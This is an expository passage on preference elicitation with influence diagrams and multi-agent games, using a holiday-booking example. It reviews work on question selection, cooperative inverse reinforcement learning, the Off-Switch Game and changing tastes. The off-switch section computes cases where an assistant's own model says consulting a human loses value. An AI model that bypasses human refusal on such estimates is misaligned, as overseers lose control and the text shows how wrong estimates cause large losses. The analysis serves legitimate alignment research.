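The proof works because, when one outcome's utility is independent of the others, the expected utility of any fixed policy is a linear function of it. The highest achievable expected utility is then the upper edge of a set of straight lines, and the best questions ask about values at its corners, where the best policy changes. The number of policies that can be best for some value of that utility never exceeds the number of nodes in the decision tree, so the search is manageable. When utilities are correlated,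 as they probably are for two outcomes that both involve a child with Down's syndrome, Chajewska and colleagues use a Gaussian approximation to choose the question but the exact distribution to decide when to stop.

### A test on 51 utility functions

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the prenatal-testing diagram, using the 51 utility functions from the San Francisco interviews. They divided these into five groups and tested the method on each group in turn, using the distribution estimated from the other four. They repeated this for every age of the mother, because her age changes the medical risks, and tried two stopping thresholds. In the results below, the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, and the ranges cover the different ages.

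| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The model has 108 outcomes, so these are very few questions. They were also fairly easy, because they were usually well away from the woman's point of indifference. The average distance was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third. The program's estimate of the loss was usually higher than the true loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than too few.

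Some recommendations were much worse than average. A loss of 0.28 is as bad as a 28-percentage-point shift in probability from the best outcome to the worst, which is large for a decision about a pregnancy. The tighter threshold cut the largest loss by about two thirds with a few more questions, so it looks like the better choice in medicine.

The test was also easier than questioning patients in a clinic. It took its answers from recorded utilities, so nobody misunderstood a question or changed her mind. Chajewska and colleagues assumed that a woman's utilities do not vary with her age, and their sample was too small to fit anything but a simple distribution with uncorrelated utilities. The experiment is good evidence that most of a utility function is irrelevant to any one decision, but weaker evidence about how many questions a real patient would need.

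### Planning several questions ahead

In step 3, the program calculates the value of each question as if no other question will follow. Chajewska and colleagues adopted this shortcut because considering every sequence of questions and answers would take too much computation. Boutilier (2002) replied in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that the shortcut can stop a system from asking anything, even when a few questions would clearly help.

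In his example, a user strongly likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, but the system doesn't know which two. Those two are worth about 0.95 to her and the other four about 0.05. Six of the available options each cover a different neighbouring pair, with an even chance of either outcome. A seventh guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

Suppose the system asks about outcome 2 and learns that she likes it. Her pair is then either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. If the system picks one of these, it is equally likely to be right, for a utility of 0.95, or half right, for 0.5. The average is 0.725, which is still less than the safe option's 0.75. If she doesn't like outcome 2, four pairs remain and the gambles are even worse. No single answer can change the recommendation, so the one-step calculation gives every question a value of zero and the system recommends the safe option.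 But if her answers are reliable, two or three questions are enough to identify the pair and raise the utility from 0.75 to 0.95, less only 0.02 for each question.

The same thing can happen with Alice. Suppose she has said "culture" and the assistant can ask further questions with 80% accuracy and independent errors, each of which lowers utility by 1 point. A second answer of "outdoor" would cancel the first and return the probability of O to 0.6, at which the assistant still books City. The second question is therefore worth nothing by itself. But if the two answers conflict, which has a probability of 0.36, a third question is worth 8.32 points. Asking the second question, and the third if necessary, gains about 3.0 points on average before subtracting about 1.4 for asking them.

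Boutilier therefore treats the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a sequence of choices by a decision maker who can't see the true state of the world. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step the system either asks a question or makes its final decision, and it keeps track of a probability distribution P over utility functions. The value of being in a state of knowledge P is:

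V(P) = max { max(d) EU(d, P), max(q) [ −c(q) + γ Σ(r) Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }

Here, d is a final decision, q is a question with cost c(q), r is a possible response, P_r is the distribution after that response, and γ is a discount factor that favours earlier decisions. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of any questions that may follow. The formula also allows for wrong answers, which the original method of Chajewska and colleagues does not.

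The equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible distributions. Boutilier approximates V and does most of the computation in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six options, this advance computation took more than three hours on a computer of the time. The system could then choose each question in several hundredths of a second. He calls the results preliminary. Errors in the approximation sometimes made the system ask nonsensical questions or go in loops.

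The one-step method is a reasonable default when single answers can change the decision, as they did in prenatal testing. It is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions if each answer provides little information or the current recommendation is a safe compromise. Boutilier notes that the method could look several questions ahead, which would fix the examples above without a full POMDP.

### Questions that people can answer

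A question is useful only if the user can answer it. People have trouble comparing outcomes that differ in more than five or six attributes, so Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, ask about a few attributes at a time, using generalized additive utility functions.

With a hotel and a price included, Alice's utility function is u₁(trip, weather) + u₂(weather, hotel) + u₃(price). To learn about u₂, the analyst has to hold the trip fixed, because u₁ links the trip to the weather. With the trip fixed at City, the analyst can ask Alice to compare combinations of weather and hotel without mentioning the price, provided that it is the same in every option. The analyst then puts the three functions on a common scale by asking two questions about complete holidays for each function. Braziunas and Boutilier combined such questions with the one-step value of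 information on a product-configuration problem with 26 variables and found the method fast enough for a live conversation.

An assistant without a prior over utility functions can't calculate a question's average value, but it can calculate how much an answer would reduce the maximum regret, which is the most the user could lose from the assistant's choice. Suppose again that Alice is an outdoor type and that City is worth between 30 and 90 to her. Beach has a maximum regret of 14, because City could be worth 90 instead of Beach's 76. Asking whether City is worth more than 76 would reduce this to zero, whatever she said. If the assistant asked whether City is worth more than 60 and she said yes, the maximum regret would still be 14. Braziunas and Boutilier's work on minimax regret also includes simple comparisons, such as whether the user prefers one partial outcome to another, because people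 find these easier than questions about gambles.

Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, begin without asking about trade-offs. They assume that the system knows the user's preferences on each attribute, such as warmth, travel time and cost, but not the weights of the attributes. If the total utility is a weighted sum, a plan that is at least as good as another on every attribute is at least as good overall. For someone who wants a warm holiday with a short journey, the system can discard Siberia in favour of a nearer and warmer place without asking which matters more. It then shows the remaining plans and asks about the trade-off likely to eliminate the most of them, repeating this until the user is satisfied.

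The elimination step can discard the better plan if the utility is not a sum. Ha and Haddawy give an example in which the total utility is the product of two attributes, each scored from 0 to 1. Plan A gives an even chance of scores (1, 0) or (0, 1), so it averages 1/2 on each attribute. Plan B gives each of those results with probability 1/4 and (1/3, 1/3) with probability 1/2, so it averages only 5/12 on each. A system that compared the attributes separately would discard Plan B, even though its total utility averages 1/18 and Plan A's is always zero.

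### Choices as evidence

Questions take up the user's time, but past choices are often available without asking. For example, looking up where Alice went on her last holiday was worth 6.2. In the diagram, a past choice is a chance node with an arrow from θ, like an answer. Its probabilities are hard to find, since nobody has asked Alice why she chose as she did.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods from AI research, infers a person's utility function by assuming that their behaviour maximizes it or comes close. If people always chose perfectly, one choice between Beach and City would reveal Alice's type. But suppose she chose Beach one year and City the next under the same conditions. Neither type would do that, and only a utility function that makes her indifferent between the two would fit both choices. Nielsen and Jensen (2004) addressed such inconsistent behaviour in influence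 diagrams by treating it as random deviation from an underlying utility function.

A common model of such deviations makes mistakes less likely when more is at stake. The probability of choosing Beach over City is:

P(Beach | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[EU(Beach | θ) − EU(City | θ)] / β))

The parameter β measures how erratic the person's choices are. At β = 0 she always picks the better option, and as β grows her choices approach a coin toss. With β = 20, outdoor Alice, who has 26 points at stake, would choose correctly 79% of the time, and culture Alice, who has 52 points at stake, would do so 93% of the time.

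One choice of Beach raises the probability of O from 0.6 to 0.94, and a later choice of City lowers it only to 0.80. The choices don't cancel out because one of them must have been a mistake, and the assumed link between stakes and errors implies that outdoor types make more mistakes. If both types erred equally often, the probability would return to 0.6. An analyst who learns preferences from behaviour therefore has to justify the assumptions about mistakes as well as the list of possible utility functions.

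### The user as a second decision maker

Both approaches so far treat Alice as a source of data, but if she knows that the assistant is learning from her, she may change what she does to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows θ, but both know the prior distribution over it. They see each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. This gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the human a reason to reveal it, although teaching and learning are not part of the game's rules. The game defines θ as static, so neither player's actions can change it.

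The common reward also avoids a flaw in copying people's preferences. A robot that copied the preferences of someone who makes coffee every morning would seek coffee for itself, when it should learn to make coffee for that person.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely, but the true value is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

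If the human ignores the robot, her best choice is to make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00, and the robot takes this to mean that she values both almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Teaching the robot this way is worthwhile whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that assumed the human was maximizing her immediate reward would misread her choice, because making one of each maximizes that reward only when θ is exactly 0.5.

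Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task. An expert who went straight to the most rewarding place taught the robot little besides where that place was. An expert who aimed to teach visited several rewarding places, which gave the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function.

Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision maker, who chooses a rule for both players. The best rule depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's probabilities for θ, so neither player needs to remember the rest of the history. However, this solution gives the best result that two perfectly coordinated players could achieve, and a real user and program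 have no chance to agree on a code beforehand.

An ordinary influence diagram can't represent this game, because it has only one decision maker. Koller and Milch (2003) developed multi-agent influence diagrams, in which each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular agent. In Alice's version, her answer is her own decision node instead of a chance node. An information arc runs from θ to the answer, because she knows her type, and another runs from the answer to Trip, the assistant's decision node. No arc runs from θ to Trip. The analyst no longer supplies probabilities for the answer, but has to find them by solving the diagram.

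The usual solution is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Alice's diagram has several. In one, she tells the truth and the assistant believes her, for an expected utility of 77.6. In another, she swaps "culture" and "outdoor" and the assistant interprets her answers accordingly, also for 77.6. In a third, she says "outdoor" whatever her type is, and the assistant ignores her and books City, for only 62. Neither can improve on this alone, because her answer doesn't affect the booking and gives the assistant no information about her type. The flight and hotel programs could also get stuck at City, because neither can improve the result alone.

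With separate utility nodes, the diagram can also represent an assistant with its own interests. Boutilier mentions a system that learns a user's preferences to increase its own profit, which might lead the user to conceal them. If the assistant earned a commission on expensive holidays, Alice would have a reason to hide how much she was willing to pay.

### Letting Alice refuse

The assistant can propose a trip and let Alice accept or refuse it, instead of asking what type she is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this structure to study whether a robot has any reason to let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Switching off has utility 0, and the planned action has utility U for the human. Only the human knows U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis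 of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes U as a random draw by "Nature" at the start of the game, which corresponds to a chance node in an influence diagram.

In Alice's version, the assistant plans to book Beach and books City if she refuses. Beach is worth 26 more than City to the outdoor type and 52 less to the culture type.

| Assistant's choice | Gain over City if O | Gain over City if C | Expected gain |
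|---|---|---|---|
| Book Beach at once | 26 | −52 | −5.2 |
| Book City at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose Beach and let Alice decide | 26 | 0 | 15.6 |

Letting Alice decide is worth 15.6, the same as learning θ exactly, because her decision reveals her type and there are only two trips. With a third trip, her refusal of Beach would not show which of the other two to book, so learning θ could be worth more.

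To state the general result, let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action when its utility is U. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The formula then becomes:

Δ = min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

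For Alice this is the smaller of 0.6 × 26 = 15.6 and 0.4 × 52 = 20.8. Neither term can be negative, so a robot that serves a rational human never loses by waiting. If it considers both a good and a bad result possible, it strictly gains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative value.

The result holds only if the human's choice is connected to U. If a lightning strike might switch the robot off, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two choices, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. An analyst who models Alice's refusal as a chance node with fixed probabilities and no arrow from θ treats her refusal like the lightning strike, so the solved diagram would show no benefit in consulting her.

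If Alice decides wrongly 20% of the time, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 26 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 52 = 8.32, the same as a question with 80% accuracy. Under the model in which she makes fewer errors when more is at stake, again with β = 20, letting her decide is worth 10.8.

Letting Alice decide is no longer equivalent to asking her a question when the assistant is more confident. Suppose the probability of O is 0.9. Booking Beach at once then gains 18.2 over City on average. Letting Alice decide gains 23.4 if she never errs but only 17.7 if she errs 20% of the time. With that error rate, the assistant does better by not consulting her, because her refusals would be mistakes more often than not. A question can't have a negative value, because the assistant is free to ignore the answer, but letting Alice decide can, because the assistant must obey a refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues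 give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

They also point out that the human may know things about the world that the robot doesn't, so her judgment can still be useful when the robot is certain of her preferences. If the assistant is certain that Alice is an outdoor type but only she has seen the 90% accurate weather forecast, letting her decide is worth 4.6, the value of the forecast.

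### When the model of the user is wrong

All these values come from the assistant's own model. A critic can object that errors in this model may lead the assistant to consult Alice at the wrong times. Suppose the assistant gives O a probability of 0.9 and assumes that Alice errs 20% of the time, when the right probability is 0.6 and she never errs. It calculates that consulting her would lose 0.5 points, so it books Beach without asking. With the correct figures, booking Beach scores 5.2 points less than City on average, and consulting her scores 15.6 more. The mistake therefore loses 20.8 points on average, which is more than the whole value of learning θ.

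Evidence can correct a bad prior. If Alice is really a culture type, each "culture" answer with 80% accuracy divides the odds of O by four. Two such answers reduce a probability of 0.9 to 0.36, and the assistant switches to City. But the assistant has to ask first, and a one-step calculation gives the question a value of zero, because after one "culture" answer the probability is still 0.69, just above the two thirds at which the booking changes. A two-step calculation gives the pair of questions a value of about 2.4. Planning more than one question ahead therefore offers some protection against an overconfident prior.

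An assistant can't learn a user's true type if its prior gives that type a probability of zero, because no answer can raise it. The designer should therefore give every plausible type at least some probability. If that probability is small, the assistant may still not ask. For example, if culture types have a probability of 1%, a perfectly reliable answer is worth only 0.52 points, so an assistant that deducts 1 point for interrupting the user won't ask.

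The list of types can also be incomplete. Suppose Alice refuses Beach because she is afraid of flying, which neither type allows for. The assistant concludes that she is probably a culture type and books City, which also involves a flight. More answers of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives, but a designer can't use their theorem to check whether a particular distribution has it. The assistant could at least watch for answers that are improbable under every type and treat them as a sign that the list is incomplete.

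A designer can also require the assistant to get Alice's consent regardless of the calculation. By the assistant's own figures, this rule would lose 0.5 points in the example above, but it would prevent an average loss of 20.8 if those figures were wrong. That small loss is worth accepting for holiday bookings. With the toddler in the car, the same rule would give control to the person least able to use it, so the designer still has to judge whose refusals should count.

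## Whether a diagram can represent changing preferences

Every method so far for learning Alice's preferences assumes that her type is unknown but fixed. Chajewska and colleagues also assumed this in their experiments, but they ended their paper by suggesting two further uses for a probability distribution over utilities. The first was to let the distribution depend on a person's circumstances. For example, practitioners had noticed that women who personally know a child with Down's syndrome tend to give lower ratings to outcomes involving one. The second was to model the probability that a user's preferences will change over time, which they called "more philosophically controversial" without explaining why. They left both ideas for later work.

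If such a model is possible, it answers the objection that influence diagrams can represent only fixed, exogenous preferences, which no decision in the diagram affects. (Preferences that some decision does affect are endogenous.) Much of the published work roughly fits this description. For example, the user's preferences stay constant in both Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game and Boutilier's model of an interview. But these researchers chose to keep preferences fixed, and the notation may allow more.

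### Four ways to draw Alice's preferences

Suppose the assistant books a series of trips. The diagram has nodes for Trip 1, Weather 1 and Utility 1, then for Trip 2, Weather 2 and Utility 2, and so on. Each utility node has arrows from its own trip and weather. There are four ways to add Alice's preferences:

| Alice's preferences | Nodes and arrows for her type | What the analyst supplies |
|---|---|---|
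| Known | None | One utility function |
| Unknown but constant | One node θ, with an arrow to every utility node | A utility function for each type, and P(θ) |
| Drifting by themselves | A node θₜ for each trip, with arrows to Utility t and to θₜ₊₁ | The same functions, P(θ₁) and P(θₜ₊₁ \| θₜ) |
| Affected by a decision | As for drift, plus an arrow from Trip t to θₜ₊₁ | The same functions, P(θ₁) and P(θₜ₊₁ \| θₜ, tripₜ) |

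Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, draws the diagrams for a known utility function and for an unknown but constant type, which he calls the decision maker's "state of mind". He allows a link between the type and the rest of the world, so the type's node can be connected to other uncertain quantities, like any chance node. In one of his examples, a kiosk manager decides each morning whether to sell ice cream or hot dogs based on the weather he expects, and the weather also affects which a customer would prefer.

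Houlding also reviews several models of drifting preferences. Meyer let a parameter of the utility function evolve at random. White considered three assumptions about how a person's trade-offs might shift between decisions: to give the most utility, to give the least, or at random. For a single trip with the usual 70% chance of sun, City would be the better choice for Alice under all three assumptions. City scores 80 to Beach's 76 in the best case, 50 to 28 in the worst, and 62 to 56.8 on average if the probability of O is 0.6.

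Economists have also modelled preferences that depend on earlier choices. In a model by Bodily and White, a person's attitude to future spending depends on current wealth and a variable that summarises past consumption. In Alice's diagram, θ₂ could play the same role by recording how her first trip affected her.

None of these graphs contains a cycle. Alice's type affects which trip suits her, and the trip affects her type, but the arrows run forward in time from Trip 1 to θ₂ and then to Utility 2. Since θ₂ is a chance node, it can have any parents that don't create a cycle, including decisions. The objection is therefore wrong about the notation, but it is still a useful warning, because an analyst who leaves out the arrow from Trip 1 to θ₂ is assuming that the trip will not change Alice's preferences.

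Adding the arrow makes the diagram harder to solve. If the user's type were constant, the assistant could average the two utility functions once and use the result for every trip. If a city trip turns outdoor types into culture types, the average depends on the earlier booking. A second trip to a city has an average utility of 62 after a beach trip, but 80 after a city trip.

### What stays fixed

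All four diagrams use the same function, which gives the utility of each combination of trip, weather and type. City has a utility of 80 for a culture type on both the first trip and the tenth. The function stays fixed while Alice's type, which is one of its inputs, changes. If the analyst thinks that even culture types will tire of cities, they can add the number of earlier city trips as another input, and the larger function is again fixed.

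A fixed outer function therefore doesn't restrict how preferences can change. It does require the analyst to decide how the preferences of different times combine. The simplest rule for T trips is to add up the utilities, each according to Alice's type at the time:

U = Σₜ u(tripₜ, weatherₜ, θₜ), for t = 1 to T

Another analyst could use θ₁ throughout and judge every trip by what Alice wanted at the start. Both influence diagrams are valid and have the same probabilities, but they can lead to different recommended bookings.

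Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this choice explicit. In their model, the probabilities for the next state of the world and the next θ depend on the current state, the current θ and the AI system's action. This corresponds to an arrow from Trip 1 to θ₂. Their θ covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Alice's problem is ambiguous if she could become either type, since outdoor types should go to the beach and culture types to the city. Carroll and colleagues point out that treating θ as part of the state of the world doesn't remove the ambiguity, because somebody still has to choose which evaluation counts.

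### Ignorance and drift look the same

Suppose the assistant has to book now and knows that Alice is an outdoor type today but has a 40% chance of becoming a culture type before the trip. The expected utilities are 56.8 for Beach and 62 for City, the same as when Alice's type was constant and the assistant gave O a probability of 0.6. A program solving the diagram with drift can start by summing out today's type, which leaves a table with 0.6 for O and 0.4 for C at the time of the trip. The two calculations are identical from then on, so the result is the same whether 0.4 is the probability that the assistant has misjudged Alice or the probability that she will change.

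The difference between a type that is unknown and one that may drift matters once the assistant can do more than book. If the assistant doesn't know her type, a reliable answer from her today is worth 15.6. If it knows she is an outdoor type now but her type may drift, asking her today is worth nothing, because she can't say what she will want later. In that case, a booking she can change just before the trip is worth 15.6, because by then she will know what she wants.

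The two cases also differ after the trip. Suppose Alice is clearly an outdoor type when she comes home. If her type is constant, the assistant should book Beach next time, for an expected utility of 76. If there is a new 40% chance that she will change before the next trip, it should book City again, for an expected utility of 62.

The number of points Alice would give up for a changeable booking can reveal how likely she thinks she is to change. If she puts that probability at p and would otherwise book Beach, a changeable booking is worth 52p to her. If she would otherwise book City, it is worth 26(1 − p). Suppose she would give up at most 5.2 points for it. Then p is 0.1 if her fixed booking would be Beach and 0.8 if it would be City. Sadowski's *Randomly Evolving Tastes and Delayed Commitment* proves a much more general result for randomly drifting tastes. A person's behaviour uniquely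 determines both the probabilities they assign to the drift and their discount rate.

If Alice's preferences can drift, people can also disagree about which of her types should determine her utility. In the calculation above, the arrow to Alice's Utility comes from her type at the time of the trip. If it came from her type today, Beach would win by 76 to 50. This disagreement can't arise when her type is unknown but constant, because there is then only one node to draw the arrow from. The disagreement may be why Chajewska and colleagues expected controversy, since the choice of arrow, unlike the probability of a change, is not an empirical question.

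### Learning one's own tastes

Alice may not know her own type either. If she has never been to a beach, she could book a beach holiday, discover that she loves it and choose beaches from then on. She would only have found out what her tastes were, but an observer might say that they had changed.

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced a theory of this kind in 1975 under the name "adaptive utility". Houlding's version starts with a person who is buying fruit for lunch and has often eaten apples but never tasted a banana. She can't be sure which she prefers, so she compares the options by their expected utility over her possible states of mind. After eating a banana, she updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Houlding assumes that her true preferences stay fixed and that she can't affect them, so only her beliefs about them change. In the diagram, θ is unknown but constant, and the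 only difference from the earlier examples is that the decision maker is uncertain about her own type.

Houlding notes that, for a single choice, the theory gives the same result as ordinary expected utility with average preferences. The results can differ when there are several choices, because an early choice can be worth making for what the person learns from it. Suppose Alice has two trips to book and thinks there is a 60% chance that she is an outdoor type. She would learn her type from a beach trip but nothing new from a city trip. If she books City first, she should book it again, for a total of 62 + 62 = 124. If she books Beach first, she can expect 56.8 from the first trip and 77.6 from the second, when she will know her type, for a total of 134.4. She should therefore book Beach first, although City is the better choice for a single trip. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe this kind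 of exploration as an investment whose return is information.

Some evidence suggests that shoppers behave this way. Houlding describes a study in which Erdem and Keane compared two models of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. In one, shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them. In the other, they buy whatever looks best at the time. The learning model explained the data slightly better. This support is modest, and people can plausibly learn about a detergent's qualities while their tastes stay the same.

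Cyert and DeGroot also thought that adaptive utility could explain fads in style, but Houlding thinks that fads more probably come from changes in what people want than from discoveries about what they wanted all along, and that a theory of evolving utility would suit them better.

The two explanations have different graphs. If a trip teaches Alice about herself, the diagram has a chance node for her experience, with arrows from Trip 1 and θ and an information arc to Trip 2. If the trip changes her, there is an arrow from Trip 1 to θ₂. They also have different consequences for probabilities. Learning can't shift the average of Alice's beliefs about her type, whatever the possible experiences r are:

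Σ(r) P(r) × P(O | r) = P(O)

After the beach trip, the probability that she is an outdoor type will be either 1 or 0, but its expected value beforehand is still 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A city trip that turned every outdoor type into a culture type would be certain to lower the probability from 0.6 to 0, which learning alone could not do.

An analyst could test whether trips change clients by having the assistant randomly book city trips for some and beach trips for others, then finding out their types. If the trips only taught the clients about themselves, about 60% of each group would turn out to be outdoor types. A lower share in the city group would suggest that city trips had changed some clients. The comparison would be unreliable if one kind of trip taught clients much less than the other, because some clients would still be wrong about themselves.

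### One decision maker with one aim

The harder limit is that a standard influence diagram has one decision maker, and the program that solves it chooses every action, including later ones, to maximize the same total utility. But a person whose preferences change may not carry out a plan she made earlier.

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that this can happen even when a person foresees all the facts correctly. In a simplified version of his model, a person at time τ gives a stream of consumption c the value:

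V(τ) = Σₜ λ(t − τ) × u(cₜ)

Here λ is a weight that depends on how far away each date is. Suppose that a reward t weeks away has a weight of 1/(1 + t), and that someone can have a treat worth 50 in four weeks or one worth 76 in five. Today these are worth 50/5 = 10 and 76/6 ≈ 12.7, so she plans to wait for the better one. Four weeks later they are worth 50 and 76/2 = 38, so she takes the first, even though neither treat has changed and she has learned nothing new. Strotz proved that someone who reconsiders a plan is sure to stick to it only if the weights shrink by the same proportion in every period, which keeps the relative weight of any two dates constant.

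Alice's problem is similar, except that her own choice causes the change. Suppose she is an outdoor type who will take three trips and books each one herself. Rain is certain on the first trip, and the other two have the usual 70% chance of sun. A city trip would permanently turn her into a culture type. By her present preferences, the first trip is worth 20 at the beach and 50 in the city, and each later trip is worth 76 at the beach and 50 in the city.

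If she ignores the change, she books City for the rainy trip and plans two beach trips afterwards, expecting 50 + 76 + 76 = 202. But after the first trip she is a culture type and books City twice more, which gives her 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 by her original preferences. If she foresees the change, she books the beach despite the rain, remains an outdoor type and gets 20 + 76 + 76 = 172. Strotz calls this second approach "consistent planning", choosing the best plan among those that one will actually follow.

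Strotz's other strategy is precommitment. If Alice can book all three trips now and can't cancel them, she can have City followed by two beach trips, for the full 202. His real-world examples include insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite low returns. He thinks people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and want to keep their options open.

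| How Alice chooses | Trips she takes | Value by her first standard |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, ignoring the change | City, City, City | 150 |
| One at a time, foreseeing the change | Beach, Beach, Beach | 172 |
| All at once, with no cancellation | City, Beach, Beach | 202 |

The economist Peter Hammond gave a general account of such cases in a 1976 paper, *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*. According to his abstract in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, it covers both exogenous and endogenous changes of taste. He calls a person who ignores the change "naive" and one who foresees it "sophisticated". Both are likely to be "incoherent", meaning that no preference relation matches their choices. In Alice's case, the same eight sequences of trips are available in every row of the table, but she ends up with a different one in each.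 No single ranking of the eight could produce all three results.

Hammond found that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices are coherent exactly when they coincide. If the first trip also had a 70% chance of sun, Alice would choose the beach every time whether or not she foresaw the effect of a city trip, so her preferences would never change. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated planners agree and an unchanging utility function can represent their common plan. When these conditions hold, an analyst can safely use an ordinary diagram with fixed preferences, even though the person's tastes could change.

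Where they don't coincide, an ordinary diagram can give the wrong answer. If an analyst draws all three trips as decision nodes and judges them by Alice's first standard, the program returns 202. This is right if the assistant will make all the bookings and keep to her original wishes, but wrong if Alice will book the later trips herself, because by then she will no longer have the aim used to calculate her choices.

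Ordinary diagrams also can't represent why Alice might want fewer options, because removing an option from a decision node never raises the best achievable expected utility. But if the travel agent withdrew all city trips after the first, Alice could go to the city once without risking the rest of her plan, and her result would rise from 172 to 202. She should be willing to give up up to 30 points to have those trips removed.

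### Giving each later self its own decisions

The fix is to treat Alice at each trip as a separate decision maker, using the multi-agent diagrams introduced earlier. Alice today owns Trip 1 and a utility node that applies the outdoor numbers to all three trips. The later Alices own Trip 2 and Trip 3 respectively, each with a utility node that depends on her type at that time. Arrows run from Trip 1 to θ₂ and from Trip 2 to θ₃, and an information arc runs from each later Alice's type to her decision.

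The analyst then works backwards:

1. On the third trip, an outdoor type books Beach and a culture type books City.
2. On the second trip, they do the same. An outdoor type now has another reason to avoid the city, since going there would change what she books next.
3. On the first trip, City leads to a total of 150 by Alice's present standard and Beach leads to 172, so she books Beach.

An analyst with ordinary software can get the same result by turning Trip 2 and Trip 3 into deterministic nodes, set to whatever each type would book. Trip 1 is then the only decision, and the diagram has a single decision maker again. The analyst still has to solve the later choices before drawing the nodes.

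Alice should sometimes risk a change in preferences that she foresees. If a city trip turns outdoor types into culture types with probability p, starting with City is worth 202 − 52p. This is more than 172 when p is below about 0.58, so she should take the risk at a probability of one half. The method also needs a rule for ties. If the trip left her with no preference between beaches and cities, starting with City could be worth anything from 150 to 202, depending on how she chose later.

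The diagram can now predict what Alice will do, but it contains several utility functions and no overall one. Strotz described the same difficulty when he called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who share an estate. Each year the oldest decides how to divide the income, then dies and leaves the decision to the next. An outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes has to choose which brother's wishes to follow. If Alice today binds her later selves to two beach trips, a later Alice who has become a culture type gets 56 by her own standard when she could have had 160.

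Strotz suggested allowing people to bind themselves if the binding starts a couple of years ahead, because they are then not accepting later burdens in exchange for an immediate pleasure. Alice's plan would fail this test if her trips were close together, since she wants to enjoy the city now and leave the burden to her later selves.

### The case for stable tastes

Some economists would reject the idea of several Alices. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Otherwise, they say, an economist can attribute any puzzling behaviour to a change in taste and stop looking for the cause.

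Their method is to redefine what people want. In their model, a household doesn't get utility directly from the things it buys. It uses them, together with its time and skills, to produce "commodities" such as music appreciation, and a fixed utility function applies to these. The amount of appreciation M at time j depends on the time spent on music, t, and on a stock of skill, S. The skill depends on earlier appreciation and on education, E:

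Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ), where Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

Someone who listens to a lot of music becomes better at appreciating it, so the same amount of appreciation takes her less time. She then consumes more appreciation for the same reason that she would buy more of anything that became cheaper.

Heroin has the opposite effect. In their account, the euphoria it produces reduces a stock of "euphoric capital", so the user later needs more heroin for the same euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria doesn't fall much as its cost rises, heroin use grows while euphoria declines. Economists can test the model's prediction that a tax would reduce an addict's consumption only a little if the habit is harmful in this sense, and by more if it is beneficial.

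The same reinterpretation works for Alice. An analyst could relabel θ₂ as "knowledge of cities", which she gains on her first visit and which makes later visits more rewarding. The arrows and numbers stay the same, but Alice now has one lifelong utility function and no conflict between selves. Starting with City is worth 50 + 80 + 80 = 210, which is more than 172, so she should go and has no reason to bind herself. The sum does not discount later trips, which fits Stigler and Becker's claim that consistently stable tastes imply no preference for earlier rewards over later ones.

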